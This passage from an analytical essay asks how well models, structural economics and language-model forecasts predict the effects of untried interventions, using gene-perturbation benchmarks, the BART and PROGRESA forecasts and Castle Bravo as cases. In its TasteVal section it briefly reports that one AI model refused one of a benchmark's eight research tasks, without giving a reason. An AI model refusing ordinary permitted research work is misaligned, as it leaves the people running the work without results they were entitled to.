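This "attribute potential" measures how much more or less likely the treatment makes each hidden state c. Suppose two models fit the data on every recorded treatment. Under the paper's conditions, some translation of one model's hidden states into the other's makes their potentials match for all these treatments. Yi and colleagues prove that the models make the same prediction for a new treatment exactly when this translation also makes their potentials match for that treatment.

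For example, suppose every candidate model must compute the potential from the description by a linear rule, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the compound's description is midway between those of chlorine and ultraviolet light, its potential is midway too, and all models that fit the records make the same forecast. If the models can assign the compound any potential, their forecasts can differ as widely as those in Worlds A and B. The theorem gives an exact condition in place of a vague question about resemblance, but the linear rule is still an assumption.

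### Genes that the model has never seen altered

The gene experiments also show how well representations work in practice. Predicting the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data is the same kind of problem as predicting the effect of the compound. GEARS, a widely used model, relates such a gene to others through a database of gene functions. Foundation models such as scGPT are supposed to have learned how genes relate to each other from unaltered cells.

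Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested these models on three experiments that silenced genes one at a time, with 134, 210 and 24 held-out genes. One baseline predicted the same thing for every new gene, namely the average expression across all the alterations in the training data. Another was a linear model:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Here Y holds the measured expression, b is the average response, G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each silenced gene. The analyst fits W to the training data. To predict the effect of silencing a new gene, the model uses that gene's row in G, which summarizes how the gene's activity changed when researchers silenced other genes.

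No deep model consistently beat either baseline. The linear model did no better overall when the researchers gave it the gene descriptions that scGPT and another foundation model had learned. A version of the linear model consistently beat everything else when it took its descriptions of silenced genes from an experiment on a different cell line (a population of cells that laboratories grow from a single source). Records of the same intervention in other circumstances helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells, but no such records exist for a truly untried action.

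The study used only four data sets, all from cancer cells, but other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. In *Systema*, a comparison across ten data sets, simple averages performed about as well as GEARS, scGPT and a third deep model.

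Averages do well because altering different genes often has a common effect. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe it as a stress response in which cells slow their growth. A forecast of this response is partly right for almost any gene, even though it contains nothing specific to that gene. Early evaluations did not always include such a forecast. For example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced the GEARS model, compared the model's single-gene forecasts with those of an earlier deep model, a no-change baseline and a method that spreads effects through an inferred gene network.

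### How the metric changes the result

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. The test covers 509 silenced genes that were absent from the training data and measures 5,000 genes in each case. GEARS's predicted expression levels had a correlation of 0.977 with the real ones, but its predicted changes from untreated cells had a correlation of only 0.076 with the real changes. A baseline that predicted the average training change for every gene scored 0.267 on the same measure.

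The first score is high because genes differ far more from one another than any one gene changes. In Gao's data, expression levels have a standard deviation of about 0.8 across genes, and the changes have one of about 0.05. If the predicted changes were unrelated to the real ones, the correlation between predicted and real levels would still be about

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.996

A forecast that nothing will change would score even higher. An approver wants to know what an action will change, so a score that rewards correct forecasts of everything else is of little use.

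Part of the failure came from training. Once Gao trained GEARS to match changes as well as levels, its score rose to 0.179, and further corrections brought it to 0.261, about the same as the average. Another test suggests that the representation also contributed. When Gao forecast each new gene's effect by averaging the effects of the recorded genes whose true effects were most similar, the score was 0.592. When Gao used GEARS's predictions to choose the similar genes, the score was 0.211. The training data therefore contained good precedents for many of the new genes, but GEARS's predictions did not reliably identify them.

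These figures depend on the set-up. GEARS was the main deep model in the study, and Gao used only 30 cells per alteration, which makes the measurements noisy. The paper also reports, based on eight test conditions, that its retrained model transferred to a new cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues and Bendidi and colleagues both say that second experiment used the same cell line as the training data. If they are right, the result shows transfer from silencing genes to activating them, not to a new cell line.

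Forecasts can reasonably be scored on more than their correlation with the true change. The average baseline makes the same forecast for every new gene, so it can't help choose between two of them. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction*, Piao, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how well models distinguish between alterations, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

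| Model | Outside knowledge of gene relations | Correlation with true changes | Telling genes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | No | 0.288 | 0.503 |
| STATE | No | 0.247 | 0.506 |
| GEARS | Yes | 0.298 | 0.529 |
| TxPert | Yes | 0.580 | 0.665 |
| AdaPert (the authors' model) | Yes | 0.619 | 0.711 |

All the genes in this test were new to the models. Models without outside knowledge about the genes did no better than guessing at telling them apart, while the best models with it did clearly better. This is good evidence that a representation can sometimes place an untried intervention usefully if it draws on what biologists already know about the gene. The comparison leaves out the average baseline, so it does not show how much of the correlation comes from the shared response. GEARS scores 0.298 here but 0.076 in Gao's study, even though both used data from silencing genes in the same cell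 line, so scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other.

### How the held-out set changes the result

Studies also differ in what they mean by an unseen intervention. Miladinović, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, report that their Large Perturbation Model outperformed GEARS, scGPT and other methods in every setting they tried. The model learns from many experiments at once and represents the alteration, the measurement and the cell type separately. However, it can predict only new combinations of alterations, measurements and cell types that each appeared in training. For example, it might forecast the effect of silencing a gene in one cell line after learning the effect in others. It cannot represent a gene that was never altered in the training data, so its success is compatible with the failures on new genes.

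Occam's main tests have the same limit. When it predicted the effects of silencing 611 genes in a liver cell line, its training data included the silencing of the same genes in other lines and of other genes in the liver line. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.400 with the true changes, against 0.233 for copying each gene's average effect from the other lines. The real measurements are noisy, and Occam's correlation exceeded the 0.372 agreement between two halves of them. In two cell lines absent from the predictor's training, copying gave the higher correlation, although Occam was better at distinguishing genes. In one of these lines, whose data came from a different type of experiment, Occam's forecasts of expression levels had more than ten times the error of predicting no change. Bendidi and colleagues did not test genes new to the model.

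Changing the held-out set can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Sharma and Zelezniak compared a linear method with a deep network on the opposite task, identifying which gene had been silenced from a cell's state. When the test cells came from new cell lines, the linear method placed the right gene in its top ten 54% of the time, and the network did so 43% of the time. When the test cells came from donors whose cells were already in the network's training data under another condition, the linear method's rate was 44% and the network's was 75%.

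The three kinds of test correspond to different questions for the utility.

| What the test holds out | Equivalent for the utility | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of genes, each altered alone in training | Chlorine with ultraviolet light | The sum of single effects beat seven deep models; Occam later beat the sum slightly on some measures |
| A gene altered before, but not in this cell line | The compound, after another town has used it | Models often beat copying the known effect in familiar cell lines, less reliably in new ones |
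| A gene never altered in training | The compound today | Averages and linear models matched several deep models; some models with outside knowledge could partly tell genes apart |

The disagreement concerns the choice of measure as well as test design. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, reports that newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better than simple baselines, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure according to the intended use. An approver deciding whether to allow a particular action needs forecasts specific to that action, and for new genes these forecasts remain the weakest part of the models' performance.

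The utility is in a worse position than the biologists. The average baseline would predict that 5.5% of samples fail with the compound, the average of 6% for chlorine and 5% for ultraviolet light. An average helps predict the effect of silencing a new gene because researchers silenced hundreds of others with the same technique in the same kind of cell, and most of them had part of their effect in common. The utility has tried only two treatments, which work in different ways, and it has no reason to think that the compound shares an effect with either. The models that did best on new genes used decades of research into how genes work together, and the corresponding knowledge for the compound would be chemistry.

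## Predicting from mechanisms and theory

A chemist asked about the new compound would work out what it does in water and compute the failure rate from that, rather than average the results for chlorine and ultraviolet light. Economists have long argued about when to trust forecasts based on mechanisms, because governments often have to choose policies that nobody has tried.

*Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) separates three tasks: evaluating policies already in place, applying their results to new settings, and forecasting the effects of interventions "never historically experienced". The utility faces all three. It may ask whether chlorine at 2.0 mg/L reduced failures last year, whether the same dose would work at a plant on another river, and what the new compound would do. Heckman writes that policy analysts have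 to solve the third kind of problem daily.

### Quantities that a new policy leaves unchanged

Economists in the "structural" tradition look for quantities that the new policy would not change, estimate them from existing records, and compute the policy's effect from them. One of Heckman's examples concerns college. In a simple model, a student enrolls if the gain in earnings exceeds the cost:

enroll if Y₁ − Y₀ − C > 0

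Here Y₁ is what the student expects to earn with college, Y₀ is what they expect to earn without it, and C is the cost of attending. Suppose tuition has varied in the past but the earnings gain from college never has. In the model, a $1,000 increase in the gain changes the left side as much as a $1,000 cut in cost. If tuition cuts of that size raised enrollment by 2 percentage points, the model forecasts the same 2-point rise for a $1,000 increase in the gain, even though nobody has observed such an increase.

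Heckman and Vytlacil, in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, consider a country that has never charged tuition. If students respond to tuition as they do to some other cost that has varied, such as travel to campus, their response to tuition can be forecast from their response to that cost.

Both forecasts assume that students give a dollar of future earnings the same weight as a dollar they are billed. But a student who doubts that the higher earnings will arrive may ignore a $1,000 gain and still respond to a $1,000 bill. Economists call a quantity policy-invariant if it stays the same when policy changes. In his lecture notes, *Econometric Policy Analysis* (2023), Heckman stresses that such quantities are invariant to a class of interventions, but "not necessarily all". An analyst therefore has to argue that the proposed policy belongs to that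 class.

The analyst does not need a complete model of the economy. For the college forecast, the analyst needs to know only how enrollment responds to cost, not the separate reasons students differ. The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that analysts can answer many policy questions with only certain combinations of a model's parameters. Heckman calls this principle Marschak's Maxim.

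The best-known account of when such quantities do change came from Robert Lucas in 1976. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern in the records may disappear once the government tries to exploit it. A standard illustration uses unemployment and inflation. Suppose that firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected:

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

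When people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% in years when inflation is 4%. A government that sees this pattern in its records may hold inflation at 4% permanently, hoping to keep unemployment at 5%. Once people expect 4%, inflation no longer exceeds their expectations, and unemployment returns to 6%. The pattern was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed. A structural modeler would include expectations in the model.

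Unlike microbes, the utility's staff may change their behavior because of what they expect the new compound to do. If operators clean the filters less often because they trust it, a forecast that assumes the old cleaning schedule will be too optimistic.

### Demand for a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden gave this approach a hard test on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, forecast how many would take BART to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running (McFadden, ACCESS, 2002).

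The theory treats each way of traveling as a bundle of qualities, such as cost, time on board and time spent walking. Each option i gets a score Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of its qualities (together with some traits of the traveler), and the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Kenneth Train, a researcher at Berkeley, reported the details in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated the weights from 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car or took the bus. Each minute of walking lowered an option's score by 0.069, and each minute on board a bus lowered it by 0.026, so commuters disliked a minute of walking about as much as 2.7 minutes of riding. The analyst entered BART's fares, travel times and walking times into the same formula, without separate weights for BART.

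According to McFadden, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, his team's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. According to another ACCESS article, BART's planners had expected 258,500 riders that year, but the actual number was 131,400.

Train's report makes this success look less impressive. His full forecast divides BART's riders by how they reach the station.

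| Way of reaching BART | Predicted share of work trips | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART trips | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The total was nearly twice the real figure, because the model predicted that about twelve times as many people would walk to the station as actually did. Train then removed the walking option, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, and recalculated. BART's predicted shares now totaled 6.3%, compared with an actual 6.2%. The figures for driving alone, carpools and buses also agree with those McFadden published. The celebrated forecast therefore appears to leave out the walking option, which the researchers could identify as the model's worst prediction only after BART had opened.

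Train looked for the cause. One suspect was the formula, which assumes that a new option draws travelers from all the others in proportion to their existing shares. The model overpredicted total use of public transit by 37%, and two alternatives without this assumption still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Nor did commuters seem to mind a minute of riding, waiting or walking differently for BART than for the bus. But when Train fitted the model again to data from after the opening, walking to BART had a clear disadvantage that none of the measured qualities explained. No earlier way of traveling had this disadvantage, so no earlier data could have revealed it. (He also found that the team had underestimated walking times to bus stops, which explains some of the smaller errors.)

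McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and overestimated people's willingness to walk. The theory failed where BART brought something new, but it worked where the railway resembled a faster bus, and the forecasts for people who reached BART by bus or car were fairly close.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

A second forecast could be checked against a randomized experiment. In 1997, Mexico's PROGRESA program began paying poor rural families for each child who attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to the program or to a control group. A year later, attendance was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the program villages, depending on the children's age and sex.

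Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, review their 2006 study of this program. They estimated a model of family decisions without using data from the households that got the subsidy, then compared its forecasts with what those households did. The model had to predict the effect of a payment that no family in its data had received.

Some simple algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose a child either attends school (S = 1) or works for a wage w (S = 0). If the family has other income y and gets a subsidy b for attendance, it can spend

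y + w(1 − S) + bS = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − S)

The right side is the budget of a family that gets no subsidy but has income y + b and a child who could earn w − b. For example, a family with an income of 100, a child's wage of 30 and a subsidy of 10 can spend 130 if the child works and 110 if the child attends school. An unsubsidized family with an income of 110 and a child's wage of 20 has the same choice. The records contain such families, and their decisions give the forecast.

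Todd and Wolpin present this rewriting for a hypothetical welfare benefit and note that it works only within the "region of overlapping support", where the data contain the matching families. In the example, predicting the effect of a subsidy of 40 would require data on a child who earns −10, and no child does. Overlap is still required, but in incomes and wages instead of subsidies.

Their model of PROGRESA is more elaborate. Each year, a couple decides whether each child aged 6 to 15 attends school, stays at home or (from age 12) works, and whether to have another baby. The model predicted that the program would add about half a year to children's completed schooling, which would otherwise average 6.3 years for girls and 6.4 for boys. Todd and Wolpin report that this is close to other researchers' estimates made without a structural model. The agreement is encouraging, but both kinds of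 estimate involve projection, because the experiment lasted only two years and nobody had observed the completed schooling of children who spent their whole school career in the program.

The forecast also assumed that families valued the subsidy only as money. But a payment can also carry a stigma or make parents feel good about taking part. In their welfare example, Todd and Wolpin show that control-group data cannot reveal stigma, because it appears only when eligible people turn down the benefit, and nobody in the control group was offered one. The forecast's accuracy suggests that such effects did not matter much in PROGRESA, but they might in another program.

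After testing the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to predict the effects of a policy that Mexico had not tried. Nearly all children attended grades three to five anyway, so they simulated ending the payments for those grades and raising the later ones by about 45%, at roughly the same total cost. In the simulation, the share of children finishing ninth grade rose by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys, while slightly fewer finished sixth grade. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago also found a large effect using a quite different model. An experiment could not have compared the two schedules, because Mexican law did not allow the government to offer eligible families different subsidies.

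### Structural modelers and experimentalists

Many economists distrust such models, with good reason, and prefer experiments or natural events that resemble them. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested whether standard statistical methods could reproduce the result of a randomized job training trial without its randomized control group. The estimates varied widely and often missed the trial's result by a large margin. Structural models also depend on assumptions about the shapes of curves and the distribution of unmeasured traits, which researchers often choose partly because they simplify computation. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called the turn toward experimental designs a "credibility revolution".

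Heckman, a defender of structural models, described their empirical record as "at best, mixed" in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999) and wrote that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. He also reported that the experimental movement regarded forecasting the effects of new policies as an impossible goal.

Structural modelers reply that an experiment measures the effect of one version of a policy in one place, and that using the result for anything else requires assumptions, stated or not. Heckman and Vytlacil argue that experimental methods need weaker assumptions because they are used for narrower questions. Using those methods to forecast the effects of a new policy requires much the same assumptions as a structural model.

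The two sides also read the job-training evidence differently. Heckman and Joseph Hotz later discarded the models that failed to fit data from before the program. Heckman says the remaining models came close to the trial's result, while Todd and Wolpin say the exercise left a substantial range of estimates.

Experimentalists would advise trying an untried action on a small scale first. This is good advice for a utility that can treat one batch and discard it, but it doesn't help when even the first trial could do serious damage, and someone still has to decide which trials are worth running. Todd and Wolpin recommend combining trials with models. Researchers would run a trial of one version of the policy, hide its results from the modelers, and trust the model's predictions for other versions only if it predicts the trial well. The trial tests the theory's assumptions together, including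 unstated ones, but only to the extent that they affect the results of the version tried.

### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

Physicists know far more about atomic nuclei than economists do about families, but physicists' forecasts can still fail if they leave out a mechanism. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was about 15.

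The fuel contained two forms of lithium, roughly 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers included this reaction in their estimate but treated lithium-7 as almost inert. Fast neutrons split it too:

lithium-7 + neutron → tritium + helium-4 + neutron

Most of the lithium therefore supplied tritium that the estimate had left out. Each reaction that produced this tritium also released a neutron that could cause further reactions. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

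The designers were right about lithium-6, but their forecast left out the reaction of lithium-7 with fast neutrons. More precise measurements of the lithium-6 reaction, or more careful arithmetic, would not have corrected that omission. A laboratory measurement of what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 could have supplied the missing term without a bomb test.

### When a mechanism supports an untried action

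These cases share a structure. Let M stand for the measured quantities through which an action works, such as travel time or a child's wage, and let m(a*) be the values that an untried action a* would produce. The forecast is

E[Y(a*)] = Σₓ E[Y | M = m(a*), X = x] · P(X = x)

This is the adjustment formula with values of M in place of the action. Older actions may have produced those values many times. The result can also fill the missing table entry in a causal model of the compound.

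The formula gives the right answer only if several conditions hold. The analyst must know what values of M the action would produce, and the records must contain those values in all the relevant circumstances. Within each set of circumstances, no unmeasured factor may distort the relation between M and the outcome, and that relation must stay the same when the new action sets M. The action must also affect the outcome only through M. The subsidy of 40 falls outside the records, and the permanent inflation policy changes the relation. BART's hidden disadvantage for walkers and the lithium-7 reaction affect the outcome without going through M.

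The analyst can check whether the records contain the required values of M, but the records cannot rule out a path that bypasses M, because the new action may be the only one with such a path.

Suppose chemists find that the utility's new compound breaks down in water and releases free chlorine, the form that kills microbes, and that the planned dose releases as much of it as a 2.0 mg/L dose of chlorine. Of the utility's 4,000 batches with that amount, 6% failed, so the forecast for the compound is 6%. By Marschak's Maxim, the utility needs to know only how often batches fail with that much free chlorine, not how free chlorine kills microbes. The earlier comparison by oxidizing strength gave the same figure but had no justification for using that feature, whereas the chemistry gives a reason to expect that the compound's effect depends on free chlorine.

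The rest of the molecule might feed bacteria in the pipes, corrode the pipes, or react with something in the river water to form a poison. In World B, where 90% of treated batches fail, some process of this kind must cause the failures. Chemists can now test each possibility separately, for instance by leaving the by-products in a beaker with a piece of pipe. Knowing the mechanism lets them break one large question about the compound into smaller ones, some of which they can answer without treating any drinking water.

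An approver can also work out how much confidence the forecast requires. Let q be the probability that some omitted path matters, and suppose that in that case the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The expected failure rate then lies between

6% × (1 − q) and 6% × (1 − q) + 100% × q

With q = 10%, the range is 5.4% to 15.4%. Untreated water has a failure rate of 10%, and the upper limit stays at or below that only if q is at most about 4.3%. So the 6% forecast alone is not enough to prefer the compound to no treatment on this worst-case basis; the utility would also need to be almost 96% sure that its chemists have left out nothing important.

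### What correct calculation adds

AI systems can now do the calculations this work requires extremely well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers initially marked several of those answers wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

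An approver can therefore worry less about mistakes in a derivation. But most of the premises in these problems were already settled. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They point out that physicists must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations. Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It required working backward from a curve to the differential equation behind it. A single problem is weak evidence, especially as this one involved some wordplay. But someone inferring mechanisms from the utility's records is also working backward from results to causes, and several mechanisms may fit.

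Checking a derivation cannot show that its premises are complete. The chemists' argument proves that 6% of samples will fail if the compound affects the water only through free chlorine. The assumption that it has no other effect can be false even if every later step is valid, and a second model that starts from the same assumption will also predict 6%. Likewise, an otherwise flawless calculation that treated lithium-7 as inert would still have badly underestimated Castle Bravo's yield.

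Research agents do make this kind of mistake. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 open-ended tasks drawn from physicists' own research, in which the agents had to choose the methods and validate the results themselves. To pass, an attempt had to satisfy numerical tests and meet the experts' essential requirements for sound research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Judged on the numerical tests alone, 46% of its attempts passed.

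Physicists then examined GPT-6 Astra's attempts and labeled 143 failures, some with more than one cause. The reasoning lacked rigor in 48% of the failures, and 34% involved poor physical intuition, such as failing to identify the main source of error in an experiment. Mistakes in physics were not the main problem. A typical lapse in rigor was "circular self-verification", in which an agent's check relies on the same wrong assumption as its result. A consequence predictor could make the same error if it reviewed its own forecast for the compound by testing only for free chlorine.

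The same abilities can help find omitted paths. Chandra and colleagues found that most models did about as well without web access, which suggests that they have memorized much of the physics literature. If chemical calculations cost about as much as those in physics, a utility could have a model that has not seen the original derivation work through a thousand possible side reactions of the compound for about $3,000. Chemists could then test the most worrying candidates. Each serious candidate that they rule out lowers q. A reaction that neither the models nor the chemists identify will be found only by putting the compound in water and observing what happens.

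## How well language models predict the results of new experiments

The utility could also ask a language model to forecast what share of samples would fail with the compound, without working through the chemistry first. Researchers have tested such forecasts mostly on experiments with people, by giving a model the description of an experiment and comparing its forecast with the result. The models do well enough that an approver might trust them on the compound too, so it matters which experiments the tests cover.

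### Survey experiments and economic trials

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data. To simulate each participant's answer, OpenAI's GPT-4 was given a description of a person, the message that person would have read and the survey question. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers with and without the message.

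GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4's training data might have included some of the results, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in that data. If the model had relied on memorized results, it should have done worse on those studies.

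Forecasts can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be the wrong size, for example if every forecast is exactly twice the true effect. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects. Someone choosing between two messages only needs to know which has the larger effect, but someone applying an approval rule with a 5% limit on failures needs to know the size. One could halve every forecast, but the factor of two comes from experiments with known results and may be different for another kind of intervention.

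The researchers also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower across the 606 effects in these studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, but language models still get some directions consistently wrong. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time. When asked repeatedly, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. It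 had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Many of the experiments were in print well before OpenAI trained the models, so the models may have recalled some of the results.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) guards against this more carefully and uses much newer models. The models read the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all randomized trials, and forecast the size of each effect without web access. Vivalt kept only studies whose results first became public in 2026, and tested each model only on results released after its training data ended. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, that leaves 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

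Vivalt expresses effects in standard deviations of the outcome. Astra's median error was 0.053, which would be 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table compares squared errors, which give the most weight to large misses. Part of every error comes from noise in the trial itself, and the last column shows the errors without that noise for the questions where it can be removed.

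| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecast of no effect, and 62% lower after correcting for noise. This is strong evidence that the model has some information about the programs. On average, the real effect was 0.86 larger for each increase of 1 in the forecast, so the forecasts were also close to the right scale. The main comparisons are with simple statistical rules, so they don't show whether Astra would beat an experienced development economist.

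Leaked results are unlikely to explain the success. Vivalt excluded any trial with earlier public findings and asked the models to flag results they recalled. The models flagged none in the remaining papers but did flag some in the excluded papers, so this check could catch at least some leaks. A few badly forecast papers also account for much of the average error, so removing a paper that a model forecast well because of a leak would not change the average much.

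### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When there is no experimental result to compare with, researchers often check whether simulated people answer as real people do. A model can pass that check without predicting the intervention's effect, because people differ from one another far more than most interventions change them. A common measure of individual forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* that a treatment effect of 5 percentage points on vaccination changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. A model that missed the effect entirely would therefore score almost as well as one that predicted it correctly. Similarly, the gene models predicted expression levels well but changes in expression badly.

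In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulations. Three language models simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions about climate change. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policy and an environmental action, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

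| | Average error on individual answers | Average error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individuals' answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. The regressions were fitted to real answers, so they are a benchmark and could not replace a forecast for an untried intervention. Across countries, the error in predicting individuals and the error in predicting effects had a correlation of only 0.10.

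Prompts that make a model's answers more realistic can make its estimates of effects worse. Li and Ji chose among prompts using only participants who had received no intervention, as someone would have to do before a trial. The chosen prompt, which gave the most realistic answers, included examples from similar respondents. It made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, and for one model the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which asked the model to reason from a psychological theory, improved the estimates in 8 of 9 combinations.

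The largest errors were in predicting what people did. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 in the real data but 0.39 or higher in the simulations, depending on the prompt. The models seem to have predicted actions from attitudes. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern.

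Batistoni and colleagues studied real behavior in two randomized trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Official records confirmed who got a vaccine. The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested the open models both as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data. They fine-tuned one version on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, another on a pilot sample of the trial itself, and a third on both.

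Without the pilot, the forecasts were erratic. In the part of the Swedish trial that the researchers held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models trained on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which is closer to the published estimate for the whole trial than to the 4.7 in the held-out data, so the paper may have been in its training data. However, OLMo 2, one of the open models, had the Swedish trial in its training data and still did not reproduce the result, so exposure alone does not guarantee a correct forecast.

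Training on the pilot made the forecasts more accurate, but this was because the models mostly repeated the pilot's own effects, including its errors. Models trained only on the pilot had a root mean squared error of 2.3 to 3.0 points in Sweden and 6.1 to 13.3 in Ghana, compared with 2.3 and 10.2 for a forecast of no effect from any treatment. Noise in the human data alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 and 14.3 points, so these two trials can't show whether a model learned anything about the treatments after seeing the pilot. The trials do show that a model can make large errors before it sees a pilot.

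Both studies used older or smaller models than Vivalt did, and newer ones would probably do better. But the objection that realistic answers are poor evidence of correct effects would still apply, because it is about what the test measures. If a simulator reproduced ten years of the utility's test results day by day, that would show only that it accurately models the river and the treatments in the log.

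### Laboratory and machine-learning experiments

Tests on laboratory work are closer to the utility's problem. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent the full description of a set of experiments and ask it to rank them by a measured result, such as the yield of a reaction. The agent has eight hours, a powerful processor and access to the web. One task was to rank 13 chemical reactions that differed in a single additive. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. Earlier tests such as SciPredict mostly required an answer in one step, without tools.

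The benchmark has 100 public tasks, built from 85 recent papers. The best of 13 agent configurations averaged 0.478. The team chose many of the tasks for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's performance, and left out series in which the result simply rises or falls with one quantity. The score is therefore little guide to how well agents would rank ordinary experiments.

An agent could find the answers to the public tasks online, so the team added 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments, which they chose without using any model's scores. On these tasks, the rankings from 12 of the 13 configurations were significantly better than chance. The results had not been released in any form, so leaked answers are very unlikely to explain this performance.

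The failures resemble those of the physics agents that checked their work against their own assumptions. Agents that ran simulations often computed something convenient that did not determine the measured result. Raising Astra's reasoning setting made its runs 4.8 times as long but did not detectably improve its score. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so an approver who asked several agents about the compound could get the same wrong answer from all of them.

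Language models now seem better at choosing experiments in machine-learning research than in any other field. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model reads each report before proposing the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the benchmark's eight tasks. On the other seven, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

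That is impressive, but the benchmark's main score rewards learning from trials in which a mistake does little harm. A poor guess in *TasteVal* wastes some processor hours, and the model can use the report to do better. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback. The result is good evidence that a model could plan the utility's beaker tests, but much weaker evidence about a forecast that has to be right before the first trial.

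### Unseen results and unsupported actions

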